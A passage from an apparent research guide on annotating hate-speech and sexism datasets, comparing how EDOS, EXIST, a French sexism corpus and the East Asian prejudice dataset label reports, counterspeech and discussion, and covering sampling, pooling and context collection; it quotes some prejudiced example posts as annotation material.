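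| "Councillor tells housing meeting…" | Not sexist | Non-sexist | Yes, reported | Non-sexist, reported sexism | In between |
| "Where does the idea… come from?" | Not sexist | Non-sexist | Probably no | Non-sexist, neither | In between |
| **Positives** | 1 | 1 | 4, perhaps 5 | 1 | Depends on the cut-off |

The Contextual Abuse Dataset's classes would also give one positive, with the second post labelled counterspeech and the last three neutral. EXIST's answer for the last post is uncertain because the post is a question that neither describes a sexist situation nor openly criticises one, though some workers might read it as criticism. EXIST's instructions don't settle such cases. One of their examples of a "no" is a tweet refusing to debate anyone who says "feminazi", even though the tweet looks like criticism of sexism.

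The difference grows with the share of reports and counterspeech in the data. Suppose a team labels 1,000 posts, of which 200 are direct harmful speech, 100 are reports, 60 are counterspeech, 40 are discussion and 600 are about something else. EDOS's rules would give 200 positives. EXIST's yes/no question would give 360 if workers answered no to all the discussion. If a platform removed every post flagged by a classifier that reproduced the EXIST answers perfectly, 160 of the 360 removals (44%) would be mistakes. The classifier's false positive rate would be 20% over all 800 harmless posts but 100% on the reports and counterspeech.

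Collapsing the video scheme into two labels does less damage, because reports and counterspeech already count as non-sexist. The team would still have the right 200 positives. But the other 800 posts would all carry the same label, so nobody could calculate the false positive rate on reports without rereading those posts. The team should keep the detailed labels even if the classifier never uses them, because it can convert them to yes/no labels at any time but would have to pay annotators again to recover the detail.

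### Merging datasets

The same post can get opposite labels under EDOS and EXIST. One EDOS comment complains that women aren't "allowed to even be neutral" and have to entertain men to avoid attack. Kirk and colleagues count it as counterspeech, and its label is "not sexist". Under EXIST's rules it would be labelled "yes", because they give that label to posts that criticise sexist behaviour.

EXIST and EDOS also conflict on reports of sexism. EXIST's instructions include the story of a woman harassed on the metro, which Chiril and colleagues also use. EXIST workers should answer yes and choose "reported", while EDOS annotators should choose "not sexist" because the woman expresses no negative sentiment against women.

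Suppose the merged dataset contains 300 reports from EXIST, all labelled sexist, and 100 from EDOS, all labelled not sexist. If the text doesn't show which dataset a report came from, the classifier will estimate a 75% chance that each report is sexist and will probably flag them all. But EXIST's tweets contain hashtags and are often in Spanish, while the Reddit half of EDOS comes from forums with their own slang. The classifier may therefore learn to flag reports that look like tweets and pass reports that look like Reddit comments.

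Testing on a held-out part of the merged data won't reveal this, because the test labels contain the same contradiction. A classifier that judges reports by their source would score well.

Kirk and colleagues did something similar on a small scale to help find comments for EDOS. They trained a classifier on seven earlier datasets, including EXIST 2021, and used each one's yes/no label even though the definitions were inconsistent. The classifier's macro F1, which averages performance over the two classes, was 80% on a held-out tenth of the merged data. That score doesn't measure how it treated reports. The merger did limited harm because the classifier only helped choose comments, which people then labelled.

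A safer way to merge the two is to convert EXIST's labels first, counting only "direct" as sexist. *AI-UPV at EXIST 2023* (2023) reports that the files contain every worker's answers to both questions. Converting each worker's answer before counting the votes can change the result. Suppose that, of six workers, two choose "direct", one chooses "reported", one chooses "judgemental", one says the tweet isn't sexist, and one answers yes but gives no intention. The yes/no vote is five to one for sexist, and "direct" is the most common intention. But three of the five workers who gave a usable answer thought that the tweet's author wasn't being sexist. Converting first gives the correct result, "not sexist" by three to two.

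This conversion only works for EXIST editions with an intention label. Labadie-Tamayo, Böck and colleagues trained a classifier on EXIST data from several years (*FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark*, 2025). That was reasonable for EXIST's own yes/no task, because the definition hadn't changed. But the 11,345 posts they used from 2022 have no intention labels, so nobody can convert them automatically. Anyone who needs them for moderation would have to relabel the positives. The negatives can keep their labels, since a post that neither expresses, describes nor criticises sexism is harmless by EDOS's definition too.

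Conversely, adapting EDOS to EXIST's definition would mean keeping its positives and having annotators search its negatives for reports and counterspeech. Before merging any two datasets, it helps to compare the labels on a few dozen reports and pieces of counterspeech from each, because most of these posts can be labelled differently even when both datasets use the label "sexist".

### Posts that do two things at once

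Some posts fit more than one class. The post "My manager told me today that immigrants are lazy. Typical Scot." reports a prejudiced remark about immigrants in its first sentence and expresses prejudice against Scots in its second. If annotators can choose only one class, they need a rule for which class takes priority.

When a post both reports prejudice and expresses it, labels meant for moderation should put the direct harmful speech first, because reporting prejudice doesn't excuse adding to it. EDOS and SWSR both have rules of this kind. In EDOS, a comment that criticises feminism as a theory and also abuses feminists counts as sexist. In SWSR, matching any one of the six descriptions is enough to label a post sexist.

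A priority rule is more arbitrary when both classes are harmless. "My manager told me today that immigrants are lazy. That's a lie." is both reported speech and counterspeech, and no moderation decision depends on which label it gets. EXIST workers must still choose one intention, and the definitions don't help them much. Plaza and colleagues define judgemental tweets as those that aim to condemn sexism, but they also say that women report sexism online to complain about it and fight it. Some disagreement between "reported" and "judgemental" therefore comes from the scheme itself.

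The video scheme allows several labels within each half. A non-sexist video can be both counter-speech and reported sexism, and a sexist one can contain both stereotypes and objectification. But a video labelled sexist can't also be labelled as reported sexism, so the scheme couldn't fully describe a video version of the post about the Scottish manager. Annotators also mark the segment each label applies to. In a text dataset, this would let them mark "Typical Scot" as prejudiced and leave the rest as a report.

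Separate yes/no questions remove the need for annotators to choose a priority:

1. Does the author express prejudice, abuse or a threat as the author's own?
2. Does the post relate what someone else said or did?
3. Does the author challenge or condemn harmful speech?

The team can then apply the priority rule itself, labelling a post as direct harmful speech whenever the first answer is yes. For the post about the Scottish manager, the answers are yes, yes and no, so the dataset records both the prejudice and the report. To measure how often its classifier flags reports that contain no prejudice, the team can later select posts with a no to the first question and a yes to the second.

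Three questions take longer to answer than one, and some combinations of answers will be too rare to train or test on. The team also has to measure agreement on each question separately, because a good average could hide poor agreement on reports. If the team can ask only one question, it should ask the first and instruct annotators to answer "no" for reports, counterspeech and discussion unless the author also expresses prejudice. It should also add an "unclear" option for quotations posted without comment.

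## Two datasets that label reports and discussion separately

In 2020, two research teams published datasets that label posts reporting or discussing prejudice separately from posts that express it. Chiril and colleagues gave reports of sexism their own class in a corpus of French tweets. In *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*, Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues separated counterspeech and discussion from hostility in English tweets posted at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Both teams trained classifiers on their labels, and their results indicate how well annotators and classifiers can make the distinction.

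### The French sexism corpus

Annotators put each French tweet in one of five classes. The direct, descriptive and reporting classes come from the speech-act argument, and the other two are "non-sexist" and "no decision". Annotators chose "no decision" if a tweet lacked context or if its sexist content was in a photo, video or link. The team removed 1,053 of these tweets, which left 11,834.

The reporting class also covers tweets that denounce sexism. *An Annotated Corpus for Sexism Detection in French Tweets* (Chiril, Moriceau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a viewer who complains about a "#sexist comment" on the emotions of female tennis players. That tweet is closer to counterspeech than to reported speech. Because the class combines the two, annotators don't have to decide whether someone is reporting sexism or condemning it, which the annotators of the Spanish-language videos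 found difficult. Discussion goes into the non-sexist class, which includes a tweet saying that the actress Laetitia Casta disagrees with #balancetonporc, the French counterpart of #MeToo.

The annotators were five master's students in communication and gender, three women and two men. They trained on 300 tweets, which the team then discarded. All five then labelled the same 1,000 tweets so that the team could measure agreement. The average kappa was 0.72 for deciding whether a tweet had sexist content and 0.71 for choosing among all five classes, so annotators who agreed that a tweet had sexist content must seldom have disagreed about whether it was a report. The 0.71 is much higher than the 0.09 to 0.46 for reported sexism in the videos, but the comparison is loose because the 0.71 averages over five classes and the video figures are for one label.

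| Label | Tweets | Share of corpus | Should it stay up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 45 | 0.4% | No |
| Descriptive | 780 | 6.6% | No |
| Reporting | 3,222 | 27.2% | Yes |
| Non-sexist | 7,787 | 65.8% | Yes |

The first three rows add up to 4,047 tweets with sexist content. By the team's own argument, only 825 of them are sexist, and the other 3,222 (79.61%) are reports. If moderators merged the three labels into a single "sexist content" label, even a classifier that reproduced it perfectly would flag every report, although reports should stay up. EXIST's yes/no label has the same problem.

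### Three ways to train a classifier

Chiril and colleagues trained classifiers on 9,451 of the tweets and tested them on the other 2,383. They tried three set-ups:

- **Two classes:** the classifier decides whether a tweet has sexist content, and reports count as positives.
- **Three classes:** the classifier chooses between sexist (direct or descriptive), report and non-sexist.
- **Two stages:** one classifier looks for sexist content, and another then separates the reports from the sexist tweets.

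The best versions of all three used BERT, a language model that other researchers had trained on a large amount of text. Almost half the tweets contained a link, so the team replaced each link with the title of the page it led to. They also gave the model features such as whether the tweet contained a reporting verb. Finally, they replaced about 170 words for places, such as "metro" and "office", with a general location marker, because women who describe harassment often say where it happened.

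The location marker raised the three-class score from 0.588 to 0.655, more than any other single replacement. However, a location is only a clue that a tweet is a report. "Women belong in the kitchen, not the office" also mentions an office, but its author is clearly expressing prejudice.

These scores are F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of posts given a label that deserve it:

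F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The overall score is an average over the classes. It was 0.824 for two classes, 0.655 for three classes and 0.717 for two stages.

The two-class set-up has the highest score, but its task is easier because it doesn't separate reports from sexist tweets. For the same reason, it would be the worst set-up for moderation, since 663 of the 851 test tweets with sexist content were reports.

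The three-class results show how well a classifier can do that.

| Class | Test tweets | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sexist | 1,532 | 0.855 | 0.842 | 0.849 |
| Report | 663 | 0.633 | 0.703 | 0.666 |
| Sexist | 188 | 0.532 | 0.392 | 0.452 |

With a recall of 0.392, the classifier found only about 74 of the 188 sexist tweets. Its precision implies that it labelled about 139 tweets as sexist, so about 65 of those labels were wrong. Even if all 65 tweets were reports, the false positive rate on reports would be only about 10%, so the classifier was fairly safe for people who reported sexism.

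Chiril and colleagues suspect that the classifier had too few examples to learn from, since the training data contained 637 sexist tweets and 2,559 reports. They tried to make more by replacing words in the sexist tweets with similar ones, producing ten variants of each tweet, but this didn't clearly help. The test set is also small, with 188 sexist tweets, so a different sample could easily have changed the recall by several points. Only seven of those tweets were direct, which is too few to judge how well the classifier detects insults addressed to a particular woman.

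### Why the two-stage scores look so good

In the two-stage set-up, the best two-class model labels every test tweet first. The best three-class model then labels only the tweets that the first model flagged as containing sexist content, and it can still label any of them non-sexist. The overall F1 of 0.717 is a real improvement on 0.655. The scores for individual classes look much better still, with an F1 of 0.942 for reports and a recall of 0.816 for sexist tweets.

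Those class scores aren't comparable with the three-class ones, because Chiril and colleagues calculated them only on the tweets that reached the second stage. If the first model labels a sexist tweet as non-sexist, the second model never receives it, and the mistake doesn't lower the 0.816. The mismatch is visible in the results, where the F1 scores for the three classes average 0.87 but the overall score is 0.717.

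The first model found 71.9% of the tweets with sexist content, which allows a rough estimate of the true recall. If it found sexist tweets and reports equally often, the two stages together would find about 59% of the sexist tweets (0.719 × 0.816), still much better than 39%. By the same calculation, the recall for reports would be about 70%, the same as with three classes. But the first model may well have missed one kind more often than the other, so a team that builds a two-stage classifier should count its errors over the whole test set.

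### Which reports the classifiers missed

Many of the misclassified reports had no reporting verb or quotation marks. One gives the name of Alain Destrem, of the French party UMP, followed by a colon and his remark that the politician Ségolène Royal, in a blue boubou (a loose robe), reminds him of his cleaning woman. A human reader recognises the name and colon as a sign of quotation. A classifier that relies on verbs such as "said" has few other cues, because almost all the other words are Destrem's.

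Irony also caused errors. One misclassified tweet sarcastically calls for unity behind a "national hero" who had Swiss bank accounts and "was not far from" #balancetonporc. In an earlier two-class experiment, a classifier misclassified a tweet that congratulates people on criticising the politician Aurore Bergé's cleavage and short skirt, and calls them "geniuses". Read literally, the tweet encourages these people, but the annotators had labelled it as a report because it mocks them.

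The Bergé tweet counted as an error because the classifier found no sexist content in it, but for a moderation team this would have been the right outcome, since the tweet would have stayed up. Most of the missed reports in the three-class test were probably similar. The classifier missed about 197 of the 663 reports and can have labelled at most 65 of those as sexist, so it labelled at least 132, or about two thirds, as non-sexist. The reports it labelled as sexist matter more, because moderators could wrongly remove them. Reports like the one about Destrem are probably overrepresented in this group, because they consist mostly of somebody else's sexist words.

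A team can't rely on reporting verbs and quotation marks to find difficult examples for training or testing. Both sets should include reports that have neither, such as "Manager: immigrants are lazy. Great first day."

### How typical the French figures are

*CoRoSeOf* (Höfels, Çöltekin and Mădroane, 2022) applied the three French labels for sexist content to 39,245 Romanian tweets. Of these, 3,897 had sexist content, and only 219 of those were reports. Merging the three labels into one would have made reports 5.6% of the positives, compared with four in five in the French corpus.

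The gap most likely comes from how the teams found their tweets. Chiril and colleagues searched partly for hashtags that women use to share stories of sexism. Höfels and colleagues searched for words typical of sexist language and for common Romanian words. Höfels and colleagues name this difference as a probable reason for the gap, though they also think that French and Romanian users may differ. They excluded tweets that contained links or came from verified accounts, which would have removed many news reports.

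When Höfels and colleagues checked tweets on which the annotators had disagreed, they also found that annotators had labelled a number of reports as direct or descriptive, perhaps through uncertainty or inattention. Overall kappa was 0.45, well below the French 0.71. This may be partly because the Romanian annotators, who were also students, practised on 50 tweets instead of 300. They also had an extra class, for offensive tweets that aren't sexist, which gave them more to disagree about.

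The four-in-five figure therefore describes the French corpus and shouldn't be used as an estimate for Twitter as a whole. It still matters to anyone who reuses the corpus. Manuel Tonneau later merged it into a larger collection of French hate speech data and converted every label to "hate speech" or "not hate speech". The collection's description points to the code for details of the conversion, and a team should check there what happened to the 3,222 reports before training on the collection.

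### The East Asian prejudice dataset

Vidgen and colleagues labelled 20,000 tweets collected through hashtags related to East Asia and the coronavirus. Their five classes apply to tweets about any East Asian "entity", which can be a people, a government, a company or a person.

| Class | Definition | Tweets | Share | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility | Abuse or intense negativity against an East Asian entity | 3,898 | 19.5% | 0.53 |
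| Criticism | A negative judgement of an East Asian entity, without abuse | 1,433 | 7.2% | 0.27 |
| Counterspeech | An explicit challenge to abuse, or a show of solidarity with its targets | 116 | 0.6% | 0.33 |
| Discussion | A tweet about anti-East Asian prejudice that neither engages in it nor counters it | 1,029 | 5.1% | 0.46 |
| Non-related | Anything else | 13,528 | 67.6% | 0.64 |

Hostility is broader than direct harmful speech because it includes abuse of institutions such as the Chinese Communist Party. Annotators also recorded the target of each hostile or critical tweet, so a team that only wants to protect people could separate attacks on people from attacks on governments.

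The dataset has no class for reported speech. *Annotation Codebook for East Asian Prejudice* (Vidgen, Hall and Guest, 2020) gives the example of a tweet that reports an arson attack on a shop selling Chinese goods and adds "my heart can't handle this". The tweet counts as discussion because its author doesn't directly challenge prejudice. "My manager told me today that Chinese people are lazy" would presumably count as discussion too.

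The same class contains tweets from people who think others see too much prejudice. Vidgen and colleagues' example of discussion is "It's not racist to call it the Wuhan virus". This doesn't imply a prejudiced claim, as "It's not racist to say immigrants are lazy" does, because the name "Wuhan virus" only says where the virus came from. Under the codebook, place names for the virus aren't hostile in themselves, but mocking names such as "Kung flu" are. Leaving both kinds of discussion up is consistent with the definitions, but a researcher studying how people experience prejudice would have to separate the shop tweet from the Wuhan tweet by hand.

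Twenty-six annotators worked on the dataset, all with at least four weeks' training from an earlier hate speech project. Two of them labelled each tweet. The kappas in the table are averages over pairs of annotators, and some pairs agreed much less than others. For counterspeech, kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.61. The dataset has only 116 counterspeech tweets, so each pair saw very few, and a handful of disagreements could change a pair's kappa a lot.

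When Vidgen and colleagues combined counterspeech and discussion into one class, its average kappa was about 0.5. This was higher than for either class alone, because two annotators who had chosen "counterspeech" and "discussion" for the same tweet now counted as agreeing. The increase over discussion's 0.46 is small because discussion makes up 90% of the combined class. Most of the remaining disagreement must be about whether a tweet belongs in the combined class.

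Merging the two kinds of tweet does little harm to a moderation team's work, because both should stay up. Merging either kind with hostile tweets would be much worse. The table below shows what a single label for all posts that express, report, counter or discuss prejudice would contain in each of the three datasets, as far as the dataset labels these posts separately.

| Dataset | Posts that express prejudice | Posts that report, counter or discuss it | Share of the single label that should stay up |
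|---|---|---|---|
| French sexism corpus | 825 | 3,222 | 80% |
| East Asian prejudice | 3,898 | 1,145 | 23% |
| Romanian sexism corpus | 3,678 | 219 | 6% |

The range is too wide to guess the share for a new dataset. A team could label a few hundred of its own positives in detail before deciding how useful the separate classes would be.

### The priority rule for mixed posts

Each tweet could have only one class, so Vidgen and colleagues ranked hostility first, then criticism, counterspeech and discussion. Annotators who thought a tweet fitted several classes had to choose the highest-ranked one. The rule gives the following labels for four of the team's own examples.

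| Tweet | Classes it could fit | Label under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "It's not fair to blame Chinese scientists, blame their lying government" | Hostility, counterspeech | Hostility |
| Chinese people aren't to blame for "Kung flu", because they can't help being dirty | Hostility, counterspeech | Hostility |
| Anyone who uses a certain hashtag for the virus is "100% pure racist" | Counterspeech, discussion | Counterspeech |
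| Someone should stop being a propaganda tool, and naming the virus after its origin "isn't racist but truth" | Criticism, discussion | Criticism |

The rule works well for the "Kung flu" tweet, whose author only pretends to defend Chinese people. It also produces sensible labels for the last two, although a different order wouldn't change any moderation decision about them, since criticism, counterspeech and discussion all stay up.

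The scientists tweet is more doubtful. Its author defends one group and attacks a government. Under the codebook, the word "lying" counts as hostile, but accusing a government of lying will often be criticism. Another annotator could reasonably choose criticism, and the tweet would then stay up. The priority rule can't settle this, because it only ranks classes that the annotator has already decided apply. The label therefore depends on whether the annotator finds hostility or criticism, and criticism had the lowest kappa of any class.

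The ranking also hides some counterspeech. A tweet that condemns racism against Chinese people and then mildly criticises the Chinese government is labelled only as criticism, which may be partly why the dataset contains so little counterspeech. Separate yes/no questions would have recorded both the counterspeech and the criticism.

Under the codebook, a tweet that quotes a slur to criticise its use counts as counterspeech, not hostility, so the ranking doesn't apply to it. For example, "please don't use language like 'oriental devils'" is counterspeech despite the insult in it. This works as long as annotators judge what the author is doing.

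### What the classifier confused

Before training, Vidgen and colleagues merged counterspeech into discussion, which left four classes. They trained eight models on 80% of the tweets and used the rest for validation and testing. The best was RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, with a macro F1 of 0.83. An older type of neural network, which represented each word without its context, reached 0.76.

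The team then read 340 tweets that RoBERTa had misclassified and sorted them by the cause of the error.

| Cause | Share of the 340 errors |
|---|---|
| Mistake by the annotators | 17% |
| Wording similar to that of another class, such as "Made in China" | 16% |
| Prejudice or criticism aimed at someone other than East Asians | 13% |
| Hostility confused with criticism | 29% |
| Non-related tweets confused with discussion | 9% |
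| Tweet that fits more than one class | 5% |
| Ambiguous tweet | 11% |

The team thought the classifier's label was better than the official one in the 58 errors it attributed to annotators. Annotators had chosen the wrong class for 36 of these tweets and wrongly marked the other 22 as relevant to East Asia. The 17% doesn't apply to the whole dataset, because the team, like van Aken and colleagues, read only cases where the classifier's label differed from the official one.

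Hostility and criticism were often confused because of tone. In an earlier version of the paper, Vidgen and colleagues give "The CCP hid information relevant to coronavirus" as an example of criticism of the Chinese Communist Party, which becomes hostility if the author writes that hiding information is "just like the CCP". The classifier labelled "gee, china was lying to us. what a bloody shock" as criticism, although its label in the dataset was hostility.

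People found this difficult too. Two experts reviewed the 4,478 tweets on which the annotators had disagreed, and for 347 of them chose a class that neither annotator had picked. In the most common of these cases, one annotator had chosen hostility, the other had chosen non-related, and the experts chose criticism.

By contrast, the classifier seldom confused hostility with discussion, as Vidgen and colleagues note in the earlier version. The tweet about naming the virus, the fourth example above, shows a more typical error involving discussion. The classifier labelled it discussion, but its official label was criticism because of the priority rule. Both labels describe part of the tweet, and neither would lead to its removal.

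This is a good argument for giving discussion its own class. The class protects posts that annotators might otherwise label as hostile, and the classifier mainly confused it with non-related tweets, a mistake that doesn't affect moderation. Telling hostility from criticism requires clearer instructions and more examples, and dropping the discussion class wouldn't make it easier.

The argument is weaker for counterspeech and for reports that repeat abuse. A tenth of the dataset contains only about 115 tweets from the merged class, and about 12 of those are counterspeech. Many of the rest probably mention racism or the name of the virus without repeating an insult, which makes them fairly easy to tell from hostile tweets. A tweet such as "My manager told me today that Chinese people are lazy" would be a harder test, because it contains the same claim as a hostile tweet.

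## Collecting the posts and their context

The French corpus contains 3,222 reports of sexism, while the East Asian dataset contains only 116 pieces of counterspeech. Some of that gap comes from the labels, but much of it probably comes from how the two teams searched for tweets. A team therefore largely sets its balance between posts that express prejudice and posts that report or condemn it before any annotator reads a post. The team also has to choose what context to save with each post, because a reply like "You're a sick person" can be abuse or counterspeech depending on what it answers.

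### Searching by keyword or hashtag

Hateful posts are rare, so many teams search for words that often occur in them. But people also use those words when objecting to them. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022) started with a list of 1,726 hate words, dropped the ambiguous ones and searched Reddit for the rest. Annotators labelled 45% of the matching comments as hate, 19% as counterspeech and the others as neutral.

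Yu and colleagues also collected the replies to matching comments, even those that contained no hate word. People can condemn a slur without repeating it, so collecting replies finds counterspeech that a word search would miss. The table compares their dataset with the East Asian data and two other datasets that they list.

| Dataset | Where the posts came from | Posts | Counterspeech |
|---|---|---|---|
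| East Asian prejudice | Hashtags about East Asia and the virus | 20,000 | 116 (0.6%) |
| Contextual Abuse Dataset | Selected Reddit communities | 27,494 | 220 (0.8%) |
| Yu and colleagues | Reddit comments with hate words, their parents and their replies | 6,846 | 1,622 (24%) |
| Binny Mathew and colleagues, 2019 | Comments under YouTube videos that attack minorities | 13,924 | 6,898 (50%) |

These shares are only roughly comparable, because the teams defined counterspeech differently and the East Asian team's priority rule left some of it uncounted. Still, different definitions alone are unlikely to explain why the shares range from under 1% to half.

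Searches for openly hostile hashtags also return a mix of hostile and non-hostile tweets. In the East Asian data, Vidgen and colleagues found that hostile tweets made up 67.5% of the uses of #fuckchina, 60.5% of #blamechina and 52.9% of #boycottchina. The other tweets aren't necessarily counterspeech, since some may criticise the Chinese government without abuse. Annotators also never saw the hashtags, so a tweet whose only hostile word was its hashtag didn't count as hostile.

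A team that wants more posts that report prejudice can search for phrases such as "told me that" or "got called a". But the classifier may then learn to treat the phrase itself as proof that a post is harmless. To prevent this, the team should also collect posts that express prejudice using the same phrases, such as "My manager told me that immigrants are lazy. About time somebody said it."

### Hiding the search terms from annotators

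Vidgen and colleagues drew half of their 20,000 tweets at random from a larger collection and half from tweets with any of 97 hashtags that seemed negative towards East Asia. Annotators who saw #fuckchina might have labelled a tweet hostile because of the hashtag alone. A classifier trained on those labels would mostly have detected those hashtags, and would have failed once people switched to new ones.

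The team replaced hashtags with neutral tags rather than deleting them, because people often use hashtags in place of words in the middle of a sentence, and deleting them would have made many tweets unreadable. For each of the 1,000 most common hashtags, an annotator chose one of five tags by topic: East Asia, the virus, both together, the virus in some other country, or anything else. All rarer hashtags got the last tag. The team made the same replacements in the text it gave the classifier.

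The neutral tags sometimes hide what the poster thinks. In one of the team's examples, "You cant trust these #YellowFever", the hashtag is an insult, but annotators saw only a tag for East Asia and the virus. The tags can also hide counterspeech, because a hashtag such as "#ChinesePeopleAreNotAVirus" would get a tag that leaves out the "not". This could be another reason the dataset contains so little counterspeech.

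Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) collected tweets for *Call me sexist, but* by searching Twitter for the phrase in the title. In a pilot, annotators who saw the phrase tended to assume that whatever followed was sexist, so the team removed it. Annotators then labelled 773 of 1,280 tweets (60%) as sexist. Removing the phrase made the labels depend on the rest of the tweet, but it also removed evidence that the writer holds the view expressed, because people who write "call me sexist, but" usually go on to give their own opinion. A team that hides search terms should store the original text, and could show it to a second group of annotators to measure how much hiding the terms changes the labels.

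### Random sampling

Only a random sample can show how common reports and counterspeech are on a platform, but random sampling is very inefficient because few posts are hateful. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) took 240,000 random tweets from a single day in 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three annotators labelled each tweet, and on average only 0.7% were hateful, so 720,000 judgements yielded about 1,700 hateful tweets. The dataset has no separate label for reports, but when the researchers looked at harmless tweets that classifiers had scored as most hateful, many mentioned hate speech. In one, the user asked whether it was "the political scientist" who had called Ukrainians subhuman.

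A sample can also be less random than described. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, examined 2,000 sentences that an earlier project had used to test a word list for grievances, the perceived wrongs that analysts look for when assessing threats of violence. Half of the sentences were supposedly chosen at random, but all of those scored close to zero on the word list. Researchers could therefore use that half to find grievances the list had missed, but not to estimate how common grievances were.

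Tian and Rizoiu built a replacement from three parts: 1,500 random sentences, 950 with high scores on the list and 950 with low scores. They drew the random part before applying the list, and they report results for each part separately. This design would also suit a dataset of harmful speech. The random part would estimate the share of posts that report prejudice, and posts found by searching would provide enough examples to train on. An average over all three parts would depend on the proportions the team chose.

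### Pooling

Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, looked for a compromise between random sampling and keyword searches. They borrowed a method called pooling from research on search engines:

1. Collect a large random sample of tweets.
2. Train five kinds of classifier on each of five older hate speech datasets, which gives 25 models.
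3. Put a tweet in the pool if any model scores it above a threshold.
4. Draw tweets from the pool at random for annotators to label.

Of the 4,999 tweets in the final set, 14.1% were hateful. For every 100 hateful tweets with a known hate word, there were 14.6 without one, which a keyword search would miss. The best earlier dataset, which mixed keyword search with random sampling, had 10.4 per 100.

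Rahman and colleagues spent about $5,000, including pilots, on three judgements for each of 9,667 tweets, or about 17 cents per judgement. In the final dataset, 14.1% of tweets were hateful, so each hateful tweet cost less than $4. At the same price per judgement, each hateful tweet would cost about $74 in a random sample where 0.7% of tweets were hateful.

Pooling probably also brings in many posts that report or condemn hate, because older classifiers often give quoted hate a high score. In Rahman and colleagues' test set, 518 of the 812 harmless tweets (64%) contained a hate word. They didn't label which of these quoted or condemned hate, so a team would have to add that label itself. The pool also leaves out reports that all the older models score as harmless, so it can't be used to estimate how common reports are.

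Pooling depends on having older datasets, which many languages lack. Rahman and colleagues therefore tested active learning, in which a classifier starts from a few labelled posts, picks the next one for annotators to label and retrains with that label. Starting from ten tweets, this method found about 80% of the hateful tweets in their pool after annotators had labelled half of it. A team could use the same method to look for posts that report prejudice, starting from a handful of examples like the manager post.

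### Writing posts instead of finding them

A team can also pay people to write posts, which lets it set the balance exactly. The best-known collections of written counterspeech are the CONAN family. *CONAN* (2019) contains 4,078 pairs of a hateful statement and an expert's reply in English, French and Italian, and its creators then expanded these pairs by translation and paraphrase. According to the survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026), more than 100 staff of non-governmental organisations wrote replies to anti-Muslim statements. The later Multi-Target CONAN grew from 880 expert-written pairs and favours informed, non-aggressive replies.

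The pairs are split almost evenly between hate and counterspeech, but they include no reports like the manager post. Their replies also differ in tone from much of what people post. One expert-written reply patiently traces a claim about Jews and greed to medieval stereotypes. Yu and colleagues found replies on Reddit that call the other person an "a\*\*hole" or "a sick person", and they describe offensive language as a common way to counter hate. A classifier trained on the expert replies could learn to treat polite posts as harmless and angry posts as harmful.

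Gligorić and colleagues used only expert-written counterspeech in their hate speech test, so the error rates they found may not apply to angry replies, or to short replies that make sense only when read with the post they answer.

Another option is to edit existing posts into contrast pairs. Samory and colleagues asked crowd workers to change as few words of a sexist post as possible so that it stayed coherent but was no longer sexist. For example, "women are usually not as smart as men" could become "women are usually not as tall as men". Workers made 2,247 edits of 1,303 posts and earned 20 cents per edit, about $450 in total. Raters then checked the edits, and the team discarded the 2.3% that still seemed sexist.

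The edits showed how much the classifiers relied on individual words. A simple model scored around 90% F1 on one set of original tweets, but below 70% when edited posts replaced all the non-sexist ones. Training on pairs of original and edited posts can reduce these errors.

But the sentence about height still uses its words rather than mentioning them, so it doesn't teach a classifier to recognise mention. To create pairs that do, a team should ask workers to keep the prejudiced claim and change only whether the author asserts, reports or rejects it. "Immigrants are lazy" could become "My manager says immigrants are lazy" or "It's a lie that immigrants are lazy". Workers should also turn real reports into direct harmful speech, or the classifier may learn to recognise the workers' style.

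Workers can also write posts to fool a model, seeing its prediction for each attempt and keeping the posts it gets wrong. Asking for harmless posts that the model flags will probably produce many quotations and denials, while asking for hateful posts that it misses will produce coded language, so the team needs quotas for both. These posts make good practice material, but the proportion of each kind reflects the instructions and one model's weaknesses, not what people post.

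### Which context to save

The first piece of context to keep is the rest of the post. Tian and Rizoiu trained two versions of a model to score sentences, one that read only the sentence and one that also read the whole post. Reading the whole post raised average precision, a 0-to-1 score for how well a model ranks the right items first, from 0.21 to 0.34 on quoted and reported speech. A team that splits posts into sentences would lose this benefit.

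Other context lies outside the post, as in these invented examples.

| Context | Post | What the context could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Parent post | "Exactly." | Whether the author agrees with "Immigrants are lazy" or with someone who called it a lie |
| Quoted post | "And he chairs the housing committee." | Whether the author is criticising a councillor's prejudiced remark |
| Linked headline | "Immigrants are lazy", followed by a link | Whether the words come from a headline about the councillor |
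| Author's profile | "'Immigrants are lazy.' Councillor at Tuesday's housing meeting." | Whether the author is a local reporter or runs an account that posts only such quotations |

The team should save all of this context when it collects the post, because people delete posts and headlines change. It doesn't have to show everything to annotators. The parent post, the quoted post and the headline usually help annotators understand what the author means. A profile is more likely to lead them to judge the person, and it can identify someone who has described abuse. It therefore makes sense to show the profile, with the name removed, only when the other context leaves a post unclear.

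Saving the parent post also lets annotators record whether a reply agrees with it. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) labels agreement separately from hate. Its annotators don't label a post as hate merely because it accuses someone of being hateful, which keeps a good deal of counterspeech from being mislabelled.

How much earlier context to collect depends on the conversation. Yu and colleagues showed annotators only the parent post, because longer threads can influence annotators' own opinions. For Instagram messages, *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) gave annotators the previous ten messages, since many messages made sense only as part of a longer exchange.

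### How context changes the labels

Experiments have found that context affects labels by different amounts and in different directions. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) summarises two early ones. John Pavlopoulos and colleagues had annotators label 250 Wikipedia comments with and without the previous comment and the title. Only 5% of the labels changed, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. When Stefano Menini and colleagues showed annotators the earlier messages in Twitter threads, the share of tweets labelled abusive fell from 18% to 10%.

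Yu and colleagues found a much larger effect. One group of annotators read the parent before labelling each Reddit comment, and a different group saw the comment alone. Their labels differed for 38.3% of comments. Some of this must be ordinary disagreement between two groups, and having a second group label the comments without the parent would have shown how much.

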